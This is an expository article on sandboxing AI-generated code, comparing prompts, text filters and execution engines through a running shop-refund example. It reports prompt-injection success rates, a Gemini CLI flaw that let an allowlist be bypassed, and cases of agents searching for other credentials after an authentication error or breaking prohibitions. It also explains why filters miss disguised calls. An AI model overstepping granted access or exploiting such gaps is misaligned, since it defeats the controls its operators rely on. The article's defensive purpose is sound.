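# Capability Whitelisting in the Runtime for AI-Generated Code

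## Why models write programs and what the runtime can withhold

Capability whitelisting limits a program to a short, predetermined list of functions, language constructs and resources. The software that runs the program supplies the list, and any attempt to use anything else fails. The idea is older than the personal computer, but it matters again because language models now write short programs that other software runs immediately, often before anyone has read them.

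A *generated program* is source code of this unreviewed kind. It runs inside an *execution engine*, which is an interpreter, a virtual machine, or a compiler together with its runtime. The engine is embedded in a *host*, the application that holds authority over files, network connections and customer accounts. What the program can do depends on how much of that authority the engine passes to it.

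### From single calls to whole programs

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers give it *tools*, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order or sending an email. They train the model to call a tool by writing a special marker followed by a structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The software around the model detects the marker, makes the call and returns the result to the model as input, as Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode*. A model working in a loop like this is called an *agent*.

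The loop is easy to control because the model can only choose from a list of tools, but it wastes tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* identifies two causes (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools). First, descriptions of all the tools usually sit in the model's input whether or not the task needs them. Carey's *Code Mode* puts the length of these descriptions at 1.17 million tokens if Cloudflare's whole interface is described as separate tools. Second, every intermediate result passes through the model on its way to the next call. An agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one service to another handles the transcript twice, which could add 50,000 tokens.

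The alternative is to give the model one tool, which runs code, and to offer the other tools as functions which that code can call. Suppose a shop promises to refund the difference when an item's price drops within 14 days of purchase, and a customer writes in to ask for it. The model may use three functions, `find_orders`, `get_price` and `issue_refund`, and it writes this:

```python
for order in find_orders("C-1042"):
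    drop = order["price_paid"] - get_price(order["item"])
    if order["days_old"] <= 14 and drop > 0:
        issue_refund(order["id"], drop)
```

With direct calls, the model would have to read the list of orders, request the prices, read them, do the subtraction itself and then request the refunds. Pydantic, which makes developer tools for Python, timed a job of about this size that used three tools to compare the weather in London and Paris. The job took four trips through the model and 12.2 seconds with direct calls, compared with two trips and 9.1 seconds with a program.

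Writing a program instead of making calls one by one saves a larger share of tokens on larger jobs. According to WorkOS's *Cloudflare* (2025), an executive at Cloudflare, which sells computing on its own worldwide network, had two agents create 31 calendar events. The agent that wrote a loop used 81% fewer tokens than the agent that made the calls one by one. For a single event the saving was 32%. Cloudflare advertises the 81% figure, and Varda, Pai and Gupta repeat it in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, but it seems to come from this single demonstration.

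Better evidence now suggests that the 81% figure is plausible for tool-heavy work. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open-weight models in a pre-registered comparison on 119 tasks in a mock office with 42 tools, and measured savings of 84%, 70% and 90%. Two of the models also succeeded more often, with the stronger rising from 86% to 99% and the weaker from 36% to about 55%. The third model's gain was too small to separate from noise. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports smaller savings, with 38% fewer billed input tokens on a benchmark with 75 tools and typically 20 to 40% fewer on production requests with 10 to 49 tool definitions. On customer-service tasks where each turn makes only one or two calls in sequence, programs cost about 8% more. A refund request from a customer with one recent order may well belong in that group.

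Accuracy is no longer much of an objection either. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with direct calls on 14 models and found programs at least as accurate in 11. The other three were older OpenAI models that, in longer scripts, wrote out the code for a line break where an actual line break belonged. Direct calls still dominate in deployed systems, as Patel and colleagues note, and Cloudflare's *Code Mode* was still labeled "experimental" in June 2026.

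### Why nobody reads the program first

There is often nobody to read the code a model writes. Varda and colleagues describe a customer, Zite, whose users build business applications by chatting. The model writes the code, and the users never see it. The service handles millions of executions a day.

Human review is weak even when a person is available to do it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user to approve each command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that review is weak. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request, partway through, showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command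 appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more other requests.

The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check, so careful owners of real systems may do better. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off, and a program with a loop is harder to judge at a glance than a single command.

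### How a name becomes a call

The engine receives the refund program as a string of characters. A parser turns the string into a *syntax tree*, in which the loop is one node, the `if` inside it is another, and `get_price(order["item"])` is a node of type "call" with a name and an argument attached. At this stage `get_price` is only a label. Many engines then translate the tree into a compact instruction format called bytecode.

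When execution reaches the call, the engine looks up the name in the *scopes* visible at that point in the program, in a fixed order. Python searches the current function's own variables, then those of any enclosing function, then the module's global names, and last the language's built-in names. The link from the name to a function or value is a *binding*. The engine follows the binding, works out the argument and makes the call. If no scope contains the name, the engine raises an error instead of making the call.

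In the refund program all three bindings lead to *host functions*, which the host supplies and which run with the host's authority. Control leaves the engine, the host's own code queries the price database with the host's credentials, and a number comes back. The power therefore lies in the binding. A generated program can contain the word `close_account` fifty times, and as long as no binding exists there is nothing behind the word to call. (Names are not the only route. Many languages let a program inspect objects at run time and walk from a harmless one to a dangerous one, a group of features known as *reflection*, so withholding names is necessary without being enough.)

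An ordinary process offers much more than three functions. If the host hands the same text to Python's standard interpreter, the program can open files with a built-in function, load networking modules with an `import` statement, and do whatever else the operating system permits the host's user account to do. Environment variables, the settings a process inherits when it starts, often contain access keys. The refund program has all this access only because of where it runs, not because anyone granted it. Such access is called *ambient authority*. Varda and colleagues warn against running generated code directly inside an application because a malicious user could easily get the model to write something harmful.

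### Capabilities, allowlists and denylists

The opposite of ambient authority is the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives the right to use it. The term goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers that many programs share. Mark Miller's 2006 thesis *Robust Composition* developed the idea for programming languages, where a reference to an object can serve as a capability. An open file handle is a capability because holding it is enough to use the file, and a program that never received the handle cannot guess it. A file path is not a capability, since anyone can type one and whether it opens anything depends on the authority of the process that tries.

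In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a boundary of this sort into the programming language Scala and set out what the language has to guarantee. Programs must be unable to forge a capability or remove the requirement to hold one. Every effect that matters for safety must also go through a capability, unless the runtime can contain it by other means. This second condition is easy to underestimate, because even printing a line of text can send data out if the output goes to a log that outsiders can read. The restricted form of Scala that Odersky and colleagues use for agents leaves out the global print functions.

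Capabilities can also keep secrets out of the program. On most platforms, Varda and Pai point out, code starts with general network access and then presents a key to each private service. With a binding, the host keeps the key and adds it to the request after the program makes the call, so the program has no key to leak. Varda (2025), in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, called this "the right model for AI agents and AI-generated code" and much easier than filtering traffic. Varda was announcing a product built on it, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. Filtering requires rules for identifying legitimate requests, and the model has to predict which requests those rules will block. A list of functions specifies in advance what the program can call, so neither is necessary.

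Such a list is an *allowlist*, or whitelist. The engine refuses everything that isn't on it, whereas a *denylist* blocks only what is listed. Pydantic contrasts a sandbox that starts with a full machine and removes the dangerous parts with one that starts from nothing and adds functions one at a time. If a developer forgets an allowlist entry, a legitimate program fails and somebody complains, but nobody complains about a missing denylist entry until a program uses what it should have blocked.

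Allowlists take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. To avoid that work, people tend to write broad entries, and a single broad entry makes the whole allowlist broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking; 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice also allows any command.

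### Four sources of harm

Anthropic gives four kinds of reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. Odersky and colleagues give nearly the same list and add hallucination, in which a model confidently makes things up.

In a generated program, hallucination typically appears as an invented function. For example, the model may call `get_order_history`, a plausible name that nobody defined. An engine that allows only a short list of functions correctly rejects the call, but the program may already have taken other actions, such as paying refunds. With ambient authority, the result could be worse, because the invented name might match a real function and calling it might have unintended effects.

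Over-helpful programs are harder to spot because they look like competent troubleshooting. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. The refund program would be doing the same if it responded to a failed `get_price` by searching for the database password. No attacker is involved, and the customer might even be pleased with the result.

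In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in the model's input, such as a customer's message or an order's delivery note, to steer what the model writes. Susceptibility varies a great deal. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents in July 2026. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's automated check on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's own automated review and 19.03% without it. A host that may change models next month can hardly rely on the Claude result for its safety. An allowlist confines an injected program to the three granted functions, but one of them pays out money.

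Finally, the model itself may be the adversary. Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud-hosted model could be cooperating fully with an attacker. A mistaken program gets through a gap in the boundary only by accident, but an adversarial model can search for gaps and write strange code that would not appear in an honest programmer's work. The boundary must therefore hold for every program the engine accepts, not just those run so far. Any bug in the *trusted computing base*, all the code that must be correct for the boundary to hold, could let a program escape.

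Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. An engine has an advantage over a reviewer here because it blocks any call to an unlisted function, whatever the motive behind it.

### What the refund program must never do

Besides calls to its three functions, the refund program needs only a loop, a condition, variable assignment, a subtraction, two comparisons, an `and`, a field lookup and a few fixed values such as the number 14. It should never be able to open a file, read an environment variable, import a module or make its own network connection. It must also have no access to the key that `issue_refund` uses to reach the payment service, or to the host's other functions, even if one such as `close_account` is in the same process. An engine can enforce these limits by not giving the program these capabilities, provided the program can't reach them indirectly.

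A list of allowed names does not enforce other rules that are just as important to the shop. The program must not refund another customer's order, refund more than the customer paid, or pay the same refund twice. It could do all of these by calling `issue_refund`, which is on the list. The list also does not stop an infinite loop, because a loop need not call anything.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls by default for actions that write data or need approval, to keep authorisation clear. Under that advice, the program would only work out the refunds and return them as proposals, and a separate call would pay them. A shop that wants the program to pay refunds has to put the checks on customer, amount and repetition inside `issue_refund`.

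## Where to enforce the limit: prompt, text filter or engine

Suppose the shop's host contains `close_account`, a function the refund program must never call. The developer can tell the model not to call it, search each program for the name before running it, or run the program in an engine that doesn't supply the function.

| Place | When it acts | What "do not call `close_account`" becomes |
|---|---|---|
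| Prompt | Before the model writes | A sentence that makes the call less likely |
| Text filter | Between writing and running | A pattern that the source text must not match |
| Engine | While the program runs | A name with no binding, or a check on every call |

A developer can, and usually should, enforce the limit in the prompt, the text filter and the engine. But only the limit in the engine holds regardless of what code the model wrote, so the safety of the accounts should depend on the engine.

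### A prompt changes the odds

A language model draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on its prompt. Adding "never call `close_account`" to the prompt makes that name less likely to appear in the program, but still possible, because the model's vocabulary is unchanged.

If the instruction works for 99.9% of programs and the shop runs 10,000 programs a day, the expected number of violations is ten a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000. They are not independent when an attacker is involved, because anyone who finds a message that gets past the instruction can send it again.

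In one careful test, agents obeyed an explicit ban in the prompt. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 14 office tasks. Each task had a target that the agent could not reach within the rules and a forbidden tool that would reach it. In one task, the agent had to process five invoices, one of which had no contract. The rules required it to suspend that invoice, but it had access to a tool called `force_code`, which the prompt reserved for a manager and prohibited for assistants. The models never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs, including 30 in which a message told the agent, while it could still use the tool, that doing so would count towards the target.

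Zero violations in 840 runs is a good record, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. Xu and Wu split the runs into groups of 56 or 84, and the true rate for a single group could be as high as 5.2% or 3.5%, respectively, at 95% confidence. Pooling all 840 runs, which is generous because the groups differ, lowers the upper bound to about 0.36%. That would still allow 36 violations a day at the shop. A tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about 11 million to show that the shop can expect less than one violation a year. The tester has to start again when the model changes. Xu and Wu also didn't include an attacker in their tasks, only a temptation to break the limit.

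Results are worse in customer service. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 165 tasks, each prohibiting some call, argument or change to a protected record. The systems broke at least one prohibition in 8.8% of the 2,640 trials. The agents saw their working instructions but not the test's list of prohibitions, so some breaches may involve rules they were never told. But some of the compliance had little to do with obedience, because in 926 of 2,176 runs on tasks that restricted a tool or its arguments, the surrounding software never offered the agent any of the restricted tools.

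In one of these tasks, a customer asks to move someone else's appointment and claims to have permission. All 16 systems had access to the function that removes appointments from the schedule. Ten called it at the first request, and three more did after the customer asked again. The three that never called it were all Claude models. The back end checked who owned the appointment and refused all 19 calls. In 12 of the 13 runs where the agent called the function, its replies to the customer still passed the benchmark's check, so someone who read only the conversation could easily have missed the attempt.

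*ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why agents break written rules. In omission, the model doesn't attend to the rule while it writes. In override, it prioritizes finishing the task or copying patterns in nearby code. Omission is especially likely when the rule sits in a file that the agent has to open for itself, because a rule that never enters the model's input can't affect its output. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. None of the agents obeyed a rule that required it to refuse the work or hand it off, and they opened the relevant policy file only 12 times in 347 unaided runs.

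Agents follow more ordinary instructions more often, but not reliably enough to enforce a limit. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions in public code repositories with the changes that agents later made there, and found a mean compliance of 59.8%. Agents always followed many of the instructions but never followed many others, so a developer who sees perfect compliance with a few instructions may still have learned little about whether agents will follow another.

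### A filter and an engine work on different things

A text filter checks the program after the model writes it and before the engine runs it. The simplest filter rejects any program that contains the text `close_account`. This also blocks some harmless programs, such as one that only mentions the function in a comment or in a message to the customer.

The more serious error is to pass a harmful program. A text filter checks only the source, but as the program runs, the engine decodes and joins strings, gives old values new names, follows references between objects and computes values that appear nowhere in the source. Many different expressions can therefore evaluate to the same function, even if the host's documentation gives it a single name. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the same problem for shell commands (the text instructions by which a user or an agent operates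 a computer), where a filter rule matches what a command looks like, but what the command does is determined only when it runs.

Chen and Lin examined 1,709 real denylists for AI agents and found that 69.0 to 98.6% of them failed to block operations they were meant to block. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) found that 10 of 11 popular open-source agents left the boundary between agent and shell exploitable. Only five of those ten had a text filter that failed; the rest had no filter or let users switch off their sandbox.

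Both surveys concern the shell, where a typical machine offers hundreds of commands with overlapping uses. A small embedded interpreter has far fewer, so a filter might well work better there, but the filter's author still has to think of every way to reach the function it is meant to block.

A filter can parse the program and check its syntax tree, which at least keeps it from confusing a call with a comment. Each such improvement copies more of the engine's behaviour into the filter, and a filter that copied all of it exactly would have to run the program. The two copies can also disagree, for instance after an upgrade that changes the language in the engine but not in the filter.

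### No checker can be right about every program

Even an analysis more sophisticated than a name search cannot determine from the source, for every program, whether it will ever reach `close_account`, and the proof is short.

Suppose somebody has written such a checker, `will_close`. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns true exactly when that program would call `close_account`. Then somebody else can write this:

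```python
if not will_close(my_own_text):
    close_account("C-1042")
```

The program includes a copy of the checker and can reproduce its own text by a standard method, so it can run the checker on itself. If the checker returns true, the program ends without closing the account. If the checker returns false, the program closes the account. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can do what `will_close` is supposed to do. The argument is a variant of the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

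*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) uses Turing's result to prove the same for agents' tools. It considers a tool that runs an arbitrary computation and attempts a forbidden action only if the computation ends. Certifying that this tool never attempts the action would require knowing that the computation never ends, and no general method can establish that. The step from one problem to the other has a machine-checked proof, written in the proof language Lean.

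Despite the theorem, a checker can still be right about the refund program, which is one short loop. David and colleagues point out that an analysis can even catch every forbidden attempt in all programs if it rejects any program it cannot clear, but then it must also reject some harmless ones. That is often acceptable for short scripts, so undecidability alone is no reason to give up static checks. The practical difficulty is that such a checker is safe only if it accounts for every way the language allows a program to reach a function, which the text filter also had to do.

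The host can withhold the function without predicting whether the program will call it. If the program reaches the call, the call fails because the engine finds no binding. For the tool that first carries out an arbitrary computation, this means the account stays open whether or not the computation ends. If it never ends, the program never reaches the call, though the host still has to deal with a program that doesn't stop.

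### Checking the calls that the engine does allow

The refund program needs `issue_refund`, so the host can't withhold that function and has to judge each call as it arrives. Judging a single call is much easier than judging a whole program. In David and colleagues' scheme, a monitor checks five things about an attempted action: whether its target is in scope, whether the action is of an allowed kind, whether any rule forbids it, whether it stays within the budget, and whether any data it discloses goes to a permitted destination. All five depend only on the action and the record of earlier ones. If the monitor keeps running totals, the time for a check grows with the number of budgets and data flows involved, however long or convoluted the program is.

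David and colleagues prove that every action the monitor allows satisfies the rules. The proof assumes nothing about the model, which may be mistaken, prompt-injected or hostile. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor and the monitor receives a correct description of it. It also doesn't cover the content of permitted messages, so a program could still put a secret into an allowed note to the customer.

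*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tests a check of this kind on coding agents. Its system, CapScope, uses a separate model call to predict which files and commands the task will need, based only on the user's request and the project's file names. Ordinary code validates the prediction and fixes it as an upper limit before any agent opens a file. An agent that delegates part of the job can pass on only permissions within that limit. The software around the model compares every tool call with the permissions of the agent that made it, so no part of the system has to recognise malicious text.

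Bouras and colleagues planted hostile instructions in five kinds of places, including documentation, source comments and test output, and had agents repair five Python programs. Under three baseline conditions, in which agents had either ambient authority or a single policy shared by all agents, the planted action took place in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. With CapScope, it took place in 3 of 75. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 without it, so the protection had little or no effect on their useful work. Five small tasks are too few to give reliable exact percentages, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

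CapScope's check runs in the host and governs tool calls, whereas an engine for generated programs governs calls inside a program. The same principle applies because both make the decision outside the model, at the moment of action. A limitation that Bouras and colleagues acknowledge also applies to both, since injected text can still lead to misuse of any authority its reader legitimately holds.

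### A list checked only at registration

Some hosts check their allowlist at the wrong time. A host typically *registers* its tools when a session starts, which includes adding their descriptions to the model's input. Later, when a call arrives, code called the dispatcher finds the matching function and runs it.

If the developer applies the allowlist only at registration, `close_account` disappears from the descriptions, but the dispatcher may still be able to run it. The model is unlikely to call a function it has no description of, though it can still guess the name or find it in a customer's message, and the dispatcher will then run the function. Like a prompt, an allowlist applied this way makes the call less likely but doesn't prevent it.

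Registration also happens too early to enforce any rule about arguments. A whitelist entry may allow a shell tool to run only one harmless command, and the host can't check the command against the entry until the tool is called.

Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, had a flaw with this effect. Its `--yolo` mode lets it act without asking for approval. According to Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the agent in this mode ignored the finer restrictions in its tool allowlist, so an entry meant to allow only `echo` in the shell tool allowed any command. Injected text could then lead to an attacker's code running on the machine, for example when a project used the agent to sort bug reports from strangers. The advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. It doesn't explain where in the code the check was missing, but the result was the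 same as with a registration-time check, because the tool was on the list and nothing compared the actual command with the entry.

Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the whole advisory under CVE-2026-12537. However, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes only the advisory's other flaw, in which the agent loaded a hostile settings file before its sandbox had started. Someone who looks up the number alone could miss the allowlist problem.

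Google fixed this in version 0.39.1 by evaluating the allowlist in `--yolo` mode as well. The advisory warns that some automated workflows may now fail until their owners extend the list. This warning shows that some workflows had been running commands their lists didn't permit.

A host can avoid this class of flaw by building the dispatcher's table from the allowlist and then generating the model's descriptions from that table. A function that isn't on the allowlist then appears in neither the table nor the descriptions. Rules about arguments belong in the code that handles the call, where no approval setting can skip them. Turning off approval should remove the confirmation step for permitted calls without changing which calls are permitted.

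### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* applies the limit while the model is writing, after it has received the prompt and before the engine runs the code. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that picks the next token sets the probability to zero for any token that could not continue a text allowed by a given grammar. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and picks among those tokens.

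Suppose the model is about to write a function name and gives `get_price` a probability of 0.6, `find_orders` 0.3 and `close_account` 0.1. (Real names usually take several tokens, but the same principle applies.) If the grammar allows only the shop's three functions in this position, `close_account` drops to zero, `get_price` rises to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and `find_orders` rises to about 0.33. An instruction in the prompt might have lowered the probability of `close_account` only to 0.001. With the grammar, the expected number of violations of this form among 10,000 programs is zero.

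A grammar can constrain what the model writes only if the host controls generation. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can apply any grammar, while one that buys a model's output from a provider is limited to what the provider's interface supports. The grammar also doesn't check programs that users paste in or changes made after generation. The engine can't distinguish these programs from the others, so it has to enforce its own list anyway.

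Constrained decoding also shares the weakness of text filters, because a grammar restricts the program's text. Useful programs need variables and strings, and in a rich language a program can use these to reach functions it never names. A grammar for a very small language could prevent this, but the protection would then come mostly from the language being small.

Preventing the model from writing a disallowed name can also replace an obvious error with a subtler one. If the model would have called a nonexistent function, such as `get_order_history`, it may instead call a permitted one that doesn't fit. The program then makes a valid call with the wrong meaning instead of stopping with an error. A mistaken call to `find_orders` may do little harm, but one to `issue_refund` could cost the shop money.

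### What prompts and filters are good for

Unlike a refusal by the engine, the prompt helps the model write a better program. Without it, the model would have to guess the names and arguments of the three functions. A prompt can also include rules that no engine could check, such as being honest with a customer about why a refund isn't due.

A filter that examines the whole program before it runs can also reject it before it pays any refunds, whereas the engine stops it only at the forbidden call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a related benefit from small checks that run just before each action and inspect its arguments and the database state. On a benchmark that graded the final state, such checks could raise the task success rate, because one wrong early change can make a task impossible to finish correctly.

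Models also rarely repeat a blocked call when they are told why it was blocked. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested a system that blocks rule-breaking calls and explains the reason to the model. Even in the layer of checks with the highest repeat rate, models repeated the blocked call only 4.08% of the time. The extra rounds of warning and repair added about six tool calls for one model and about ten for another.

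A ban in the prompt adds even less overhead, only a few words of input. In Xu and Wu's tests, models obeyed it just as completely at a low reasoning setting as at the maximum, and the low setting used about 43% fewer output tokens. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) ran four coding agents with their approval requests switched off and found that they rarely tried to cross the limits set for them when nobody was pushing them to. Where nothing enforced a limit, 4 of 60 runs crossed it with a neutral text in place of the rules file. Since crossings are that rare, a prompt can prevent most trouble, but a shop handling 10,000 programs a day needs a further safeguard.

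A sensible design for the refund program describes the three functions in the prompt, uses a text filter to reject programs that plainly name others before they start, and leaves `close_account` out of the engine. The host should log every rejected program and every failed lookup. A failed lookup of `close_account` deserves particular attention because the program was written despite the prompt's instruction and then passed the filter.

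## Choosing an execution engine

Leaving `close_account` out of the engine protects the accounts only if the program has no other way to reach them. Engines differ greatly in what a program can reach before the host grants it anything. In standard Python, the refund program starts with all the ambient authority of its process, which the developer then has to remove, while in the smallest languages it starts with little more than arithmetic and lists.

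### Full Python with parts removed

CPython, the standard Python interpreter, lets a host supply the table of built-in names when it runs a program. If the host supplies an empty table, `open` and `import` stop working, and the three refund functions are the only names left. The model can still use nearly all of Python's syntax, and the program starts in about 0.1 ms, according to Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives*.

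The weakness is in how the program calls host functions. `get_price` is an ordinary function object in the host's memory, so calling it crosses no boundary. Because the program holds the object itself, it can use Python's reflection features to reach everything the object refers to. Healey writes in *Running Untrusted Python Code* that building a sandbox by removing parts of the runtime is a common mistake.

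Several tools restrict more than the built-in names. RestrictedPython rewrites the syntax tree before CPython runs it. For example, it replaces each attribute read with a call to a guard function that the host supplies. The local executor in smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library, walks the syntax tree and evaluates each node itself, and it allows the program to import only listed modules. The values and modules it handles are still real CPython objects.

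A third tool, safepyrun, combines RestrictedPython's guards with lists of permitted functions. Its documentation, *safepython*, shows that keeping CPython lets programs use ordinary imports and NumPy, the usual library for numerical work. When a program finishes, safepyrun returns most of its variables to the caller's namespace, which is convenient for an analyst working with a model in a notebook. But the tool restricts only writing to listed directories, not reading, and one documented example reads a system file outside them. That is too permissive for the refund program, which must never open a file.

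The best-documented attempt to make this approach secure is pysandbox, which the CPython developer Victor Stinner worked on for three years. He abandoned it in *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013), a few weeks after participants in a security contest found two ways to escape the sandbox in less than a day. Neither of his two reasons for abandoning it depends on those particular flaws.

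One consideration in choosing an engine was the amount of code that had to be trusted. A boundary inside CPython holds only if the whole interpreter is correct, and two directories of Python 3.4's source alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Permitting only a short list of names doesn't reduce that amount much, because even a program that can use only strings relies on a lot of code. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes a later message in which Stinner counted about 20,000 lines of C behind Python's string type.

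The other reason was that the protections had made pysandbox impractical, in Stinner's view, for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. They blocked operations as basic as deleting an entry from a dictionary, and the host couldn't pass its own objects into the sandbox. These restrictions limited what developers could write without making the sandbox secure.

Stinner concluded that the whole Python process belongs inside an external sandbox. Healey built a small sandbox in which the process permanently gives up its own permissions before running the program. The Linux kernel then lets it write to two output channels that are already open and refuses nearly everything else. But such a process also can't look up a price. The sandboxed version of PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, addressed this by replacing every call to the operating system with a message containing the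 operation's name and arguments. A separate controller process read the message, decided whether to allow the operation, and sent back a result. That version is no longer maintained, but newer engines use the same arrangement.

### JavaScript isolates with explicit bindings

JavaScript is easier to confine because the language has no function for opening a file or a network connection. Any such function comes from the application that embeds the JavaScript engine. Cloudflare's *Security model* states the principle as "No API means no access," and Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers, a service for running code supplied at run time, gives a program no function for accessing the server's file system.

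Network access needs more care, because programs there do have two functions for it, `fetch` and `connect`. According to Cloudflare's *Egress control*, setting the `globalOutbound` option to null makes both throw an error. The program can then reach the outside only through the bindings that the host passes in. A developer whose program needs a library that makes its own web requests can't use null, and has to send those requests through a gateway that inspects each one.

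With three bindings, the refund program would call something like `env.SHOP.get_price(item)`. `env.SHOP` is a *stub*, a stand-in object that can only send messages. The runtime turns the call into a message, delivers it to the host's code and returns the result. Unlike the restricted CPython program, this one never holds the host's function object.

Each program runs in an *isolate*, an instance of V8 with its own memory. V8 is the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome and the largest part of the trusted computing base. It has to parse, interpret and compile any JavaScript while isolating thousands of programs that share one process. When announcing a product built on V8, Varda and colleagues admitted that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines.

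Cloudflare compensates with further layers. It blocks the whole process from the file system and the network, separates customers by level of trust, and installs V8's security patches in under 24 hours. Corry and Gupta's *Safe in the sandbox* describes another layer, which uses a processor feature to label each isolate's memory with one of about 12 keys. If one isolate tries to read another's memory because of a bug, the hardware stops the read when their keys differ, which happens in about 11 cases out of 12. A developer who embeds V8 in their own application gets none of these protections and has to keep up with the patches themselves.

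Even a flawless engine can leak data between tenants that share a process. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* reports that researchers used one Cloudflare program to recover a secret they had planted in another, at up to 12 bits per second. They exploited a side effect of how processors execute instructions ahead of time, not a bug in V8. Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack. Giving every customer a separate process would make such leaks harder, but Cloudflare estimates it could easily take ten times as much processor time.

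A model that writes JavaScript can use nearly all of the language. Dynamic Workers also accept Python, but Varda and colleagues say that short JavaScript programs load and run much faster. They also say that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. At the price announced with the open beta, $0.002 for each new program, the shop's 10,000 programs a day would cost $20, excluding processor time.

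### WebAssembly and its declared imports

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from many languages. A WebAssembly *module* can do arithmetic, read and write its own block of memory, and call functions, but no instruction opens a file or contacts a server. A module must declare each outside function it needs as an *import*, with a name and a type. The host supplies a function for each import when it loads the module, and if one is missing, the module doesn't load. The import list is an allowlist that the host can read before anything runs.

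A basic call passes only numbers, so to get the price of a lamp, the module writes the word "lamp" into its own memory and calls `get_price` with the text's address and length. The host's function checks that this range lies inside the module's memory, reads the text and returns the price as a number.

This would suit the refund program if the model's code were compiled into its own module. In practice, models write Python, and the module is usually an entire CPython interpreter, so every program run in it gets the same imports as the interpreter. Many of these come from WASI, a standard set of imports for features such as files and clocks, which lets a program access only the directories and environment variables that the host makes available. To offer `get_price`, the developer has to build another import into the interpreter or exchange messages with it through an open file.

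Running CPython in a WebAssembly module keeps all the C code that worried Stinner, but a memory bug in that code now damages only the module's own memory. The host's safety therefore depends on the WebAssembly runtime and the functions behind the imports rather than on CPython. If the developer tries to give a function to one part of a Python program and hide it from another, safety depends on CPython again, because both parts run in the same module.

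The model can write almost anything it would write for ordinary Python. Pydantic tested a Python build that runs in wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, and found that opening a network socket or starting another program or thread raises an error. Packages written purely in Python work, but those that contain C code need a special build.

Pyodide, a version of CPython for the WebAssembly engine in web browsers, installs many of those packages ready-made. But a program in Pyodide can also run JavaScript in the surrounding runtime, so what it can reach depends on that runtime. Pydantic, which sells a competing engine, rates Pyodide's security on a server as poor. The objection is sound, because the browser normally confines that JavaScript and a server has no browser. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* keeps the browser's protection by having the application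 send the generated program to the user's browser and run it there. This works well for drawing a chart, but the shop can't use it to decide refunds, because a customer who controls the browser can change the program or its result.

### An interpreter written from nothing

Monty, Pydantic's engine for generated code, is a new interpreter, written in Rust, for part of Python. It doesn't run on CPython, although three of its minor standard modules reuse CPython's source. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a program in Monty can't open a file or a connection because the interpreter has no operation for doing so. By default, a program can use the clock and the operating system's source of random numbers, but the host can change this.

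The host passes in a table of names and functions, and the call to `get_price` then goes as follows:

1. The interpreter finds no definition of `get_price` in the program and asks the host for the name.
2. The host looks it up in the table. If the name is there, the program receives a stand-in for the function, and otherwise an error.
3. When the program calls the stand-in, the interpreter stops and sends the host the function's name and the arguments.
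4. The host runs the real function with its own authority and sends back the result, and the interpreter carries on from where it stopped.

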